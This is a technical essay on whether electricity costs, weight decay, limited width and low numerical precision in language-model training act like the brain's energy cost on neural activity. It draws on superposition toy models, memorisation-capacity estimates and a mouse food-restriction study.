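Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints*, argue that ordinary processors have no energy cost like that of neural tissue, because they execute every operation regardless of a connection's strength. The number of operations is indeed the same, but the measurements show that zeros can still save electricity. In Levy and Baxter's terms, r is 1 if the cost is counted in operations, but not necessarily if it is counted in joules.

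Even so, power use is a poor measure of activity. Gregersen and colleagues found that widening the spread of the values had no significant effect on power, and that raising their average could reduce it. Zeros usually reduced power, but in sorted matrices of floating-point numbers, power rose as zeros were added until they made up 30 to 40% of the entries. They suspect that power depends on how many bits flip between 0 and 1 inside the chip. This would fit the weak effect of size, since the numbers 50 and 100, for example, differ by a single bit in the usual 16-bit formats. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) reports that larger models, larger batches and longer sequences also generally increase power during fine-tuning, until the GPU approaches its limit.

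Even if power rose in exact proportion to activity, the weights would be unaffected, because the gradient comes from the loss, which includes the model's predictions but not its energy use. If engineers trained the same model twice with the same starting weights, data and settings, once with free electricity and once with expensive electricity, the two models would be identical apart from rounding differences. A GPU at its power limit might complete fewer steps before a deadline, but the limit would not push any step towards lower activity.

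The electricity bill could still influence which models engineers build or keep, but they can reduce it without making the neurons less active. Gregersen and colleagues propose sorting a network's weights so that the chip uses less power. Sorting can reorder the neurons within a layer without changing how strongly each one responds to a given input.

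## Does weight decay charge for activity?

Weight decay, unlike electricity costs, is part of the rule that updates a model's weights. At each step, AdamW shrinks every weight by the fraction ηλ. The usual strength is λ = 0.1, the value that Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, list for GPT-3, LLaMA and Llama 2. Since a unit's activation depends on its incoming weights, keeping those weights small might also keep its activation small.

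### Why decay could act as an activity cost

The argument is clearest for a network with one layer of ReLU units and an older form of decay, which adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Suppose a unit's incoming weights have a norm of 4 (the norm is the square root of the summed squares) and its outgoing weights have a norm of 1. Leaving out λ, the unit's penalty is

½(4² + 1²) = 8.5

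Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α doesn't change the predictions. With α = ½, both norms become 2 and the penalty falls to ½(2² + 2²) = 4. The unit's activation also halves on every input.

For any norms a and b, the penalty after rescaling is ½(α²a² + b²/α²). Its minimum is ab, reached when α² = b/a. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) uses this step to prove that, for networks with a single output, penalizing all the squared weights gives the same solutions as an L1 penalty on the outgoing weights alone, provided that no unit's incoming norm exceeds 1. An L1 penalty can push weights to exactly zero, so weight decay could make a ReLU network sparse even though it penalizes only squared weights.

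However, rebalancing can increase activity. A unit with an incoming norm of 1 and an outgoing norm of 4 also starts with a penalty of 8.5. The penalty falls to 4 when α = 2, which doubles the unit's activation.

### Decay removes units rather than responses

A feed-forward unit in a language model writes to thousands of entries of the residual stream. For networks with several outputs, Neyshabur and colleagues replace the L1 penalty with a group lasso, which adds up the norms of the units' outgoing weight vectors. This penalty tends to keep or remove all of a unit's outgoing weights together.

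The reason is that the penalty is λs, where s is the unit's strength, defined as the product of the two norms. The penalty's slope is therefore λ no matter how small s becomes. If a slight increase in s from zero would reduce the prediction loss by less than λ times that increase, training removes the unit for all inputs.

The expression λs has no term for how often the unit fires. For example, one unit might fire only on text about tennis and another on every token. For simplicity, we assume each has an outgoing norm of 1 and an activation of s whenever it fires. All amounts below are per unit of strength.

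| | Tennis unit | Always-on unit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens on which it fires | 1 in 1,000 | All |
| Reduction in loss when it fires | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Reduction in loss, averaged over all tokens | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Weight penalty, with λ = 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |
| Activity charge, with c = 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |

The weight penalty removes the tennis unit and keeps the always-on unit, while the activity penalty does the opposite. The closest counterpart to weight decay in the brain's energy budget is therefore the energy used to maintain a neuron.

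AdamW probably makes this difference smaller, because it scales up the small gradients of rarely used units but not the decay. The amount of decay still doesn't depend on how often a unit fires.

Weight decay can weaken a useless response if the incoming weights behind it serve no other purpose. Often, though, two kinds of text activate a unit through the same weights. Suppose tennis texts give a ReLU unit the input (1, 0) and tax-law texts give it (0.6, 0.8). With incoming weights of (1, 0), the unit's response is 1 to tennis and 0.6 to tax law. Changing the weights to (1, −0.75) reduces its response to tax law to zero and leaves its response to tennis unchanged. Its total response to the two inputs falls from 1.6 to 1, but the sum of its squared incoming weights rises from 1 to 1.56. A penalty on activity would therefore encourage this change, while weight decay would discourage it.

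### Low rank in attention

The algebra also applies to attention, where a head's scores depend only on the product of its query and key matrices. The rank of that product is the number of independent directions the head uses to compare tokens, and the product's singular values measure how strongly the head uses each one. Kobayashi and colleagues proved that a penalty on the squared entries of the two matrices has the same local minima as a penalty on the sum of the product's singular values. Decay can therefore remove weak directions completely, as it can remove weak units.

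Kobayashi and colleagues show that, in a two-layer linear network with suitably standardised inputs, the penalty reduces each singular value of the product of the two weight matrices by λ and removes those no larger than λ. If the values would otherwise be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, setting λ to 0.4 removes the first two and reduces the others to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. If the network stored the product as a single matrix, the same penalty would divide every value by 1.4 and remove none.

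They also trained transformers with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens using AdamW. Stronger weight decay lowered the rank of both the query-key product and the value-projection product, the latter of which determines what an attention head adds to the residual stream. The weights of Llama 2 7B were also close to the balance between paired matrices that the theory predicts.

The effect looks weaker in more recent models. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained OLMo-2 models with a billion parameters and found that the query-key and value-projection products both had nearly full rank at λ = 0.1. Raising λ to 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but left the value-projection product close to full rank.

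Even a large reduction in rank would not make a head less active. Its attention weights still sum to one for every token, so it attends just as much but compares tokens along fewer directions. The penalty also does not favour separate directions over mixtures of them, because rotating the query and key dimensions together changes neither the query-key product nor the sum of squared weights.

Decay seems to matter more in the feed-forward layers than in the attention layers. With attention decay fixed at 0.1, Kobayashi and colleagues raised feed-forward decay from 0 to 0.25, and perplexity (the exponential of the loss) fell from 11.92 to 11.52. With feed-forward decay fixed at 0.1, perplexity stayed between 11.67 and 11.72 as they varied attention decay over the same range. These results show that feed-forward decay improves predictions, but they don't show whether it makes the units less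 active.

### Normalisation and the effective learning rate

In a transformer, many weights can shrink without affecting the predictions. One way is to shrink the whole residual stream. Another is to halve the incoming weights of a feed-forward layer and double the gains of the RMSNorm before it, which leaves the layer's hidden activations unchanged. Engineers often exempt the gains from weight decay, and then this second change lowers the penalty without changing the predictions.

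Even when the length of a weight vector doesn't affect the predictions, it affects how fast the vector changes direction. A training step of length 0.1, at right angles to a weight vector of length 10, turns the vector by about 0.6 degrees. If decay has shortened the vector to 5, the same step turns it by about 1.1 degrees. The effective learning rate, η/‖w‖, accounts for this by dividing the learning rate by the norm of the weights. For weights whose length doesn't affect the predictions, decay acts through this ratio.

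If every step has length ηu and is at right angles to the weights, the norm R stops changing when the growth from the steps balances the shrinkage from decay:

R² ≈ ηu² / (2λ)

At that point each step turns the weights by about ηu/R = √(2ηλ) radians, or 0.44 degrees with η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1. This angle depends on the product of η and λ, so doubling either has the same effect. Without decay, R keeps growing and the turns get smaller.

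Some recent results with Muon, a newer optimizer, are consistent with this. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) proposes shrinking the weights by λη²/η_max at each step, where η_max is the peak learning rate. When the learning rate is half its peak, this method shrinks the weights a quarter as much as it does at the peak, while ordinary decay shrinks them half as much. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) found that most of the new method's advantage disappeared when the product of learning rate and decay was also well tuned for ordinary decay.

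### Reproducing the loss curve without decay

*Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) tests whether decay helps language models only by changing the effective learning rate. The researchers trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, using AdamW with a peak learning rate of 0.0006. They compared decay of 0.1 and 0.3 with no decay. Each run had 50,000 steps, with 256 sequences per step and, in most experiments, 256 tokens per sequence.

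Both runs with decay had a higher loss for much of training but a lower loss at the end. Preventing overfitting can't explain this, because the model without decay did about as well on new text as on its training text. D'Angelo and colleagues attribute the pattern to the higher effective learning rate. Larger turns make the weights noisier and keep the loss higher for a while, but they also move the weights faster towards a good solution. The noise fades as the learning rate falls towards the end of training.

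They tested this by training without weight decay but adjusting the learning rate throughout so that η/‖w‖ matched its value in the runs with decay. In 32-bit precision (float32), the loss followed the same curve as with decay. So the improvement doesn't depend on the weights being small, as long as the learning rate compensates for their size.

With bfloat16, the 16-bit format that most language models use in training, the matched runs diverged partway through, meaning their loss shot up and did not recover. In a separate experiment with sequences of 1,024 tokens and a learning rate of 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without decay diverged late in training, while float32 remained stable. Reducing the learning rate to 0.0006 also prevented the divergence but slowed training. Decay kept the bfloat16 runs stable at the higher rate and gave a lower final loss.

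D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", meaning it doesn't help by directly favouring simpler solutions. Their evidence for language models comes from small networks, and they acknowledge that they ran no truly large-scale experiments.

### Equal loss does not mean equal activity

Two models with the same loss curve may still work differently inside. In the matching experiment, the model without decay has larger weights, and its activations might also be larger or less sparse. Matching η/‖w‖ for the whole network also doesn't guarantee that each layer or unit learned at the same relative speed in both models. To rule out an effect on activity, researchers would have to compare the matched models' activations unit by unit.

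Weight decay can change a model in ways the loss doesn't reflect. Han and colleagues trained OLMo-2 models with a billion parameters on 140 tokens per parameter, varying the decay. The loss was slightly worse with λ = 0.3 (2.621) than with λ = 0.1 (2.609), but after further training on reasoning tasks, the model with stronger decay did better.

They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a weighted sum of a model's internal values. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and sorted news articles by topic. They were generally more accurate on models with stronger decay, so sentiment and topic were easier to read from those models. But a probe can combine thousands of values, so its accuracy doesn't show whether any single unit tracks sentiment or whether most units are inactive. The effective learning rates weren't matched in these comparisons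 either, which may explain some of the differences in accuracy.

### What decay does to activity

Decay acts slowly at common settings. A weight that receives no gradient shrinks to about 37% of its size over

1/(ηλ) = 1/(0.0003 × 0.1) ≈ 33,000 steps

Han and colleagues cite Wang and Aitchison, who showed that AdamW's weights are a moving average of past updates and that this number of steps is the average's time scale. The time scale gets longer as the learning rate falls during training.

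The unit from earlier outputs 50 although nothing downstream uses it. As long as its outgoing weights stay at zero, only weight decay acts on it, reducing its output to about 18 after 33,000 steps and below 0.5 after about 150,000. With even a small penalty on activity, AdamW could bring an incoming weight of 0.02 to zero in about 70 steps.

Decay can also make units more active, as in the tax-law example, because a unit sometimes needs large negative weights to stay inactive. In *Weight Sparsity Complements Activity Sparsity in Neuromorphic Language Models*, Mukherji, Mayr and colleagues (2024) found this kind of conflict in a language model whose gated recurrent units send a signal only when their internal state exceeds a learned threshold. Training on small text collections tended to make the weights and biases negative, which kept many units below their thresholds.

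Stronger decay pulled the network's weights and biases back towards zero and changed its activity. Decaying the weights had a larger effect than decaying the biases. The best predictions came at a decay of about 0.14, and Mukherji and colleagues describe a trade-off between decay and sparse activity. The architecture is quite different from a transformer's, so the size of the effect may not be the same in transformers. But decay works against any unit that relies on negative weights or biases to stay silent.

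The best evidence that decay limits activity in transformers concerns the overall size of their outputs. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) describe training Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, with the Muon optimizer. Muon makes each update to a weight matrix about equally strong in all directions, and its original version had no weight decay. When they scaled up that version, the weights and the layers' outputs kept growing until they were too large for bfloat16 to represent precisely. Between 256 and 512, for example, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 2 apart, so adding 0.5 to 300 has no effect.

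Liu and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens using the Muon optimizer with and without weight decay. Without decay, the model learned faster at first, but some of its weights grew too large. With decay, it ended with a lower validation loss than with either plain Muon or AdamW.

Decay stops this growth when it removes as much from a weight as each update adds. The Moonlight recipe scales Muon's updates to a typical size of 0.2η per weight, where η is the learning rate. If every update pushed a weight in the same direction by that amount, the weight would stop growing when ηλw = 0.2η, or at w = 2 for a decay coefficient of λ = 0.1. Without decay, it would grow without limit. RMSNorm limits the length of the vector that a feed-forward layer reads, so a limit on a unit's incoming weights also limits how strongly the unit can respond to any input.

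But this limit does not depend on how often a unit responds. A unit that reaches its maximum on every token and one that reaches it on a single token can have weights with the same norm, and therefore the same decay. Other ways of controlling the weights can apparently achieve much of the same effect as decay. *Muown* (2026) describes a version of Muon that directly controls the norms of the rows in each weight matrix, and in a feed-forward layer a row holds one unit's incoming weights. Adding decay to this version had only a marginal effect, whereas plain Muon did best with λ = 0.1. Decay may also affect massive activations and the amount of superposition, but it would do so through the weights.

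### Stronger decay when data repeat

Weight decay has a different role when a model sees the same text many times, because the model can then memorise it. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited the training data to 200 million tokens, which could be repeated. With the usual decay, adding repetitions or parameters eventually raised the loss on new text, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

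They then tuned decay, learning rate and the number of passes through the data together. The time scales in the last column follow from their settings.

| Parameters | Passes through the data | Learning rate | Best decay | 1/(ηλ), in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.003 | 0.8 | 417 |
| 300 million | 16 | 0.003 | 1.6 | 208 |
| 600 million | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 | 313 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 | 313 |

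The best decay for the two largest models was about 30 times the usual 0.1. With these settings, larger models consistently did better. When Kim and colleagues averaged the predictions of many models, the best decay for each model was lower, perhaps because averaging also reduces the harm from overfitting.

Decay here does seem to discourage solutions that fit only the training text. Grokking, in which a small network starts to generalise long after memorising its examples, is another case of decay favouring solutions with small weights. The tennis unit example suggests one reason. A unit that memorises a single passage helps only when that passage appears, but decay shrinks its weights at every step. A penalty on activity would hardly affect such a unit, because it almost never fires.

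Three papers from 2026 support the link with repeated data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* reports that a model with 30 million parameters needed weight decay as high as 1.6 when trained on many repeats of its data. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* improved training by using one set of embeddings for both input and output, applying decay to it, and changing how sequences are packed. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, a decay of 1.0 gave a lower loss than 0.1 when models trained repeatedly on 250 million tokens with enough compute. When models trained on their data only once, 1.0 was worse at every compute budget.

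Han and colleagues found a less clear pattern for models that see each text once. At 20 tokens per parameter, the decay that gave the lowest loss ranged from 0.5 to 1.0, depending on the model. At 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 was better than 0.3 or 1.0. Developers often train on far more data than that. Kim and colleagues report that models that must be cheap to run are now trained on up to 2,000 tokens per parameter. Very strong decay is therefore least likely to help in long runs on fresh text.

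### Verdict

Weight decay is not a substitute for an activity cost.

| Condition | Does weight decay meet it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Depends on activity for each input | No. It depends only on the weights |
| 2. Operates during learning | Yes, at every step |
| 3. Rises with each unit of activity | No. Less activity can require larger weights |
| 4. Resists rescaling | Only partly, because of normalisation |
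| 5. Distinguishes individual neurons | In feed-forward layers, but not within an attention head |
| 6. Strong enough | Strong decay changes the solution, but not by charging for activity |

The failures on conditions 1 and 3 are decisive. Levy and Baxter's argument for sparse firing requires an active unit to use more energy than a silent one, but weight decay penalizes weights regardless of activity. It could still help make an activity penalty effective, since Whittington and colleagues' corrected theorem requires a limit on the readout weights. In a transformer, though, this help is incomplete, because the model could shrink its embeddings, its attention outputs and the incoming weights of its ReLU units by the same factor, leaving the units' outgoing weights unchanged. Every unit's activation would fall, but RMSNorm would restore the stream's length and the predictions would stay the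 same. Weight decay would not prevent this, because no weight has to grow.

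## Does limited width favour the same codes as limited energy?

Engineers fix a model's width before training, which limits its number of units and residual-stream dimensions. A brain also has a limited number of neurons. Neither has enough units to use a separate one for everything it might represent. In a simple counting problem, a shortage of units and a shortage of energy favour opposite kinds of code.

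### Labelling 1,000 items

Suppose a network has to give each of 1,000 items its own pattern of active and silent neurons. With 1,000 neurons, it needs only one active neuron per item. With 20 neurons, three must be active, because there are only 190 ways to choose two neurons but 1,140 ways to choose three. Ten neurons have just 1,024 on-off patterns, so the network has to use nearly all of them. Even if it skips the 24 patterns with the most active neurons, an average of 4.9 neurons are active per item.

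A shortage of neurons therefore favours codes with more active neurons per item, whereas a shortage of energy for spikes favours the 1,000-neuron code because it has the fewest.

Brains use energy for upkeep as well as for spikes. If every neuron needs one unit of energy for upkeep and an active neuron needs k units more, a pattern with A active neurons out of N takes N + kA units. Wang and colleagues use the same sum and calculate the number of codes as the number of ways to choose A neurons out of N.

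| Neurons | Active per item | Energy at k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 | 1,010 | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| 46 | 2 | 48 | 66 | 246 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 3 | 23 | 50 | 320 | 3,020 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 15 | 59 | 502 | 4,926 |

As each spike uses more energy, the best of these four codes has more neurons and fewer of them active. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* cites an experimental estimate of k between about 10 and 100. In that range, the best code has either 20 neurons with 15% active or 46 neurons with 4% active. Attwell and Laughlin, in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, likewise predict codes with at most 15% of neurons active at once, which save energy and get more computing power from a fixed number of neurons. The results agree only loosely, because k depends on the length of the time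 step and the choice of 1,000 items is arbitrary.

In a dense feed-forward layer, k is zero if cost is counted in operations. The sum then reduces to N, and the 10-neuron code, with about half its neurons active, is the best of the four.

The counting problem assumes that only one item is present at a time. But a sentence has many properties at once, and a network that represents them with overlapping patterns can confuse one with another.

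### The toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this trade-off in a small network that squeezes n features through m hidden dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises

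L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i matters. S describes how rare the features are in the data. It doesn't set how many hidden units are active.

Without the final ReLU, the best network represents the m most important features in orthogonal directions and drops the rest. Overlapping directions would let it keep more features, but in a linear network the interference always outweighs the benefit. A ReLU can filter out some of the interference.

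The smallest case has two features and one hidden dimension. The network can keep the first feature and drop the second, with W = (1, 0), or store them in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1). Under this second arrangement, an input of (0.8, 0) gives h = 0.8 and outputs of 0.8 and 0, which match the input exactly. An input of (0.8, 0.5) gives h = 0.3 and outputs of 0.3 and 0, which are both wrong by 0.5.

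Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is present. If the first feature has an importance of 1 and the second an importance of I, the average losses are

dropping: I(p/3 − p²/4)

overlapping: (1 + I)p²/6

The first formula assumes that the bias sets the dropped feature's output to its average. When p is small, dropping is worse because its loss is roughly proportional to p. Overlapping only causes errors when both features are present, which happens with probability p². If the features are equally important, overlapping is better when p is below 0.57. If the second feature is only a tenth as important, p has to be below 0.16. Elhage and colleagues compared such solutions with trained networks and found that the best one changes abruptly as importance and sparsity vary.

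Larger networks can pack features in more elaborate ways. One network had two dimensions in which to represent five features of different importance. When all five were always present, it kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

These hidden dimensions resemble the residual stream in that rotating them doesn't change the outputs. To study individual units, Elhage and colleagues also trained a network with 40 hidden ReLU units to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were always present, each unit served a single feature. When each feature was present 10% of the time, a few units were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all were highly polysemantic. The width stayed the same and nothing penalised activity, so making the features rarer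 was enough to make polysemantic units worthwhile.

### Why the energy theorem predicts separate units

The theorem by Whittington and colleagues predicts one factor per neuron, whereas the toy model predicts mixed units when features are rare. The two predictions don't conflict, because their premises differ:

| | Corrected energy theorem | Toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | At least one per factor | Fewer than the features |
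| Activity | Penalised | Free |
| Recovery of the data | Exact | Errors allowed, weighted by importance |
| Code | Linear and nonnegative | ReLU on the outputs, and in some versions on the hidden units |
| Rare features | Not required | Needed for extensive overlap |

When there are fewer neurons than factors, no linear code can recover all the factors exactly, so the theorem's solution cannot be reached. The toy model then has to drop features or represent them with interference.

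Penalising activity also changes the code the toy model learns. Elhage and colleagues report that an L1 penalty on the hidden activations removes superposition but raises the loss. The penalty also favours separate units over mixtures, as in the earlier example with two edges. Rescaling can't get around the penalty, because the model uses the same matrix W to store the features and to read them out.

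Limits on energy and width differ in how they affect a unit that responds to both tennis and tax law. If each topic appears on one token in 1,000 and they never coincide, the mixed unit is active on two tokens in 1,000. Replacing it with two dedicated units leaves the total activity unchanged and removes the ambiguity about which topic is present. A penalty on activity would therefore not discourage the split, but under a width limit the second unit has to be taken from another use.

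Elhage and colleagues make the same argument about computation. They think superposition would probably not be optimal if only active neurons used computation, and their preliminary comparisons support this. They therefore expect mixture-of-experts models to have less superposition.

They also mention a neuroscience hypothesis in which both limits matter, but in different places. Neurons within a brain area would use sparse codes, and the brain would compress these codes to send them to other areas along a small number of axons. If so, even a brain with a strict energy budget would have dense, mixed codes where connections are scarce.

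### How width changes the loss

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used a similar toy model in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* to study how the loss falls as width grows. They made some features more frequent than others and varied the degree of superposition with a weight-decay coefficient from −1 to 1. Positive values shrink the weights as usual, while negative values push each feature's vector towards a length of 1.

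With strong positive decay, the network represented about as many features as it had dimensions, mostly the frequent ones, whereas with negative decay it represented nearly all the features. This fits the earlier example in which decay removed the rarely used tennis unit. Decay can thus reduce superposition without penalising activity, because the weights needed to represent a rare feature can add more to the weight penalty than they subtract from the loss.

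When the network dropped most features, its loss depended on how often the dropped ones appeared, but when it represented all of them, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, for a wide range of feature frequencies. This is because the average squared overlap between many vectors of length 1 in m dimensions can't be much below 1/m. For 50,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap is at least 0.015, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction.

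Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its vector from the matrix that produces the final output scores. The squared overlaps between these vectors fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^0.91. At that rate, doubling the width removes about 47% of that part of the loss.

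The exponent is evidence against a model that simply drops rare tokens. Token frequencies fall roughly in inverse proportion to their rank, so the loss from dropped features would decline very slowly as width grows. But wider models in these families are usually deeper too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width. Liu and colleagues argue that the loss due to limited depth may fall at a similar rate, though they don't know its exact form.

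They also don't know why language models represent so many tokens without negative decay. They suggest that the usual next-token loss may encourage this, because giving a rare token a vector that points away from the others helps the model avoid predicting it by mistake. Decay may therefore have a weaker effect in a language model than in the toy model.

### When a model starts dropping features

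Even if all features are equally frequent and important, a narrow network may represent some and ignore others. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained toy models on 10,000 such features, of which 50 were present on average. As they widened the network, it represented more of the features until none were left out. The width at which this happens grows roughly as

E · ln(n/E)

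where E is the average number of features present. Here the formula gives about 265, to be multiplied by a constant that depends on the data. When feature frequencies were uneven, the network needed more width to represent every feature.

Well below this width, adding dimensions changes the loss little. Well above it, the loss is about C/m for a constant C, so one more dimension reduces it by about C/m², which is the shadow price of width. Doubling the width cuts the shadow price to a quarter, but it stays above zero as long as the features outnumber the dimensions. A model can therefore represent every feature and still benefit from more width, because the extra width reduces interference between features.

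Above the critical width, the loss also grows roughly with the square of the number of features present. In the example with 10,000 features, reducing the average number present from 50 to 25 would cut the loss to about 28% of its previous value. This is the closest that limited width comes to penalising activity. The toy model can't change how many features are present in the data, but a language model might learn features that are rarely present together, since these interfere less.

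A layer with few active features can still have many active units, because the direction for a single feature can involve every unit in the layer. For example, the 10-neuron code from the counting problem represents one item at a time, but about half of its neurons are active.

### Bits per parameter

Widening a layer adds parameters, which also lets a model remember more. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li estimated how much factual knowledge language models can store, using controlled datasets of facts written as tuples, such as a country, the word "capital" and the name of the city. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter, even with weights reduced to 8 bits. By this estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits of knowledge, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

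Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that GPT-style models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. They measured this with uniformly random data, which contain no patterns to generalise from, so anything a model learns about them is memorisation. The amount memorised levelled off as the dataset grew.

The two figures differ at least partly because they measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model could retrieve and use in other tasks, which plausibly takes more parameters than memorising a random sequence. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats 3.6 as a refinement of the earlier 2 and combines them into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but the same model could have a capacity of 2 bits per parameter for usable facts and 3.6 for random data.

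Measured capacity also depends on the training set-up, so none of the measured values is a universal constant for transformers. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted Morris and colleagues' approach to small transformers that learned random labels, and found only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter. Its measurements didn't use the best checkpoint from each run, which may have lowered the result.

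Even the highest estimate of capacity is small compared with the training text. At 140 tokens per parameter, 3.6 bits per parameter is 0.026 bits per token. Memorising a token that the model would otherwise predict with a probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit, so the model could memorise about one such token for every 40 tokens of training text and would have to rely on general patterns for the rest.

Whether a model reaches the limit when storing facts depends on which facts it needs. An encyclopedia may fit in 14 billion bits, but *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all of Wikidata, a large public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. A stored fact takes up the same number of parameters however often the units that retrieve it fire.

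### Superposition in full-size models

The toy model's predictions are hard to test on large language models because the models' true features are unknown. Researchers can look for candidate features with dictionary learning, which describes each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Guo and colleagues note that this method has extracted millions of directions from language models, whose hidden layers usually have only thousands of dimensions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first released in 2024, applies it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-size commercial model.

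The number of directions is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers choose the size of the dictionary. Elhage and colleagues had already noted that it is hard to know how many features to look for. The results fit superposition, but they don't show how many features the model uses.

Features in language models seem to be arranged differently from those in the toy model. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), a study of how correlations between features shape superposition, notes that related categories in language models form shapes unlike the toy model's regular ones, and that models can represent whole numbers along a helix. Most of the toy experiments used independent features. When Elhage and colleagues added correlations, features that appeared together took directions at right angles where there was room, while features that never appeared together tended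 to take opposite directions. Interference in a language model may therefore be lower than a formula for independent features predicts.

The toy model's prediction seems more accurate for individual units. Elhage and colleagues report that units in the first feed-forward layer of transformer language models are often extremely polysemantic. They suggest that this layer distinguishes between meanings of the same token, such as "die" in English and in German, and each such meaning is rare.

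### Verdict

When features are rare, limited width favours mixed units over the separate units that an energy limit can favour, so it can't substitute for a penalty on activity.

| Condition | Does limited width meet it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Depends on activity for each input | No. The number of units is the same for every input |
| 2. Operates during learning | Yes. The gradient reflects interference between features |
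| 3. Rises with each unit of activity | No. Interference rises with the number of active features, which is not the same as unit activity |
| 4. Resists rescaling | Rescaling adds no units, but there is no charge on activation size to escape |
| 5. Distinguishes individual neurons | Not in the residual stream. In feed-forward layers, the activation function does this, not the width |
| 6. Strong enough | Yes, when useful features outnumber the available dimensions |

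A width limit favours codes in which features share directions or units, because sharing reduces the number a model needs. The limit probably binds in the residual stream of today's language models, since they need to represent far more than a few thousand features and their loss still falls as they get wider. It needn't bind equally everywhere, because engineers can remove whole layers from some trained models with little harm. Spare units in a layer would reduce the pressure to mix features, but they would not favour low activity.

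## Does low numerical precision act as a cost?

A model's width sets how many numbers a layer computes, and engineers also choose how many bits to use for each number. A 16-bit number can take up to 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so using fewer bits makes every signal coarser. Brains also limit precision, because a precise signal can take more energy than a rough one.

### Cheaper, less precise vision in mice

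In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* (2022), Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues restricted the food of male mice for two to three weeks, until the mice weighed 15% less. They then recorded from neurons in the primary visual cortex while the mice watched natural scenes and moving gratings. The mice could eat until they were full before each recording, so hunger on the day doesn't explain the results.

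| Measurement | Food-restricted mice compared with controls |
|---|---|
| ATP used for excitatory synaptic currents | 29% lower |
| Spike rate | No detectable change |
| Input resistance (voltage change per unit of current) | 22% higher |
| Resting potential | 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the firing threshold |
| Range of angles a neuron responds to | 32% broader |

The ATP figure is a calculation from the measured currents, but separate imaging confirmed that the neurons used ATP more slowly.

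Each open synaptic channel let in less current, and the neurons compensated by becoming more excitable. They kept firing at the usual rate, but random fluctuations in voltage had more effect. Weak inputs triggered spikes more often, so each neuron responded to a wider range of angles. The mice could still tell very different gratings apart, but they did worse than controls when the angles differed by 7.5 degrees. Ten days of leptin, a hormone that fat tissue releases, restored the tuning, which suggests that the brain regulates this energy saving rather than simply running short of fuel. The effect may be weaker in females. *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction* reports that orientation selectivity, a related measure, fell by 27% in males and by a statistically insignificant 13% in females.

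These neurons saved energy without firing less, so even in a brain, a penalty on precision can differ from a penalty on activity. They were also less selective, whereas the energy arguments predict more selective neurons. The neurons had in effect rescaled their signals by combining smaller currents with a higher gain, which added noise.

### Rounding after training and during training

Engineers often quantize a model only after training, rounding its numbers to fit into fewer bits. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *EfficientLLM* that rounding to 4-bit integers reduced memory and energy use by a factor of up to 3.9 and lowered average task scores by 3 to 5%. Rounding after training can damage what a model has learned, but it can't have influenced how the model learned it. Keeping only the models that still perform well after rounding would add little selection pressure.

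If rounding happens during training, the loss depends on the rounded numbers. In quantization-aware training, engineers simulate the rounding, often only for the weights, so the model can adapt to it. In low-precision training, the model also computes with rounded activations, which can make training faster.

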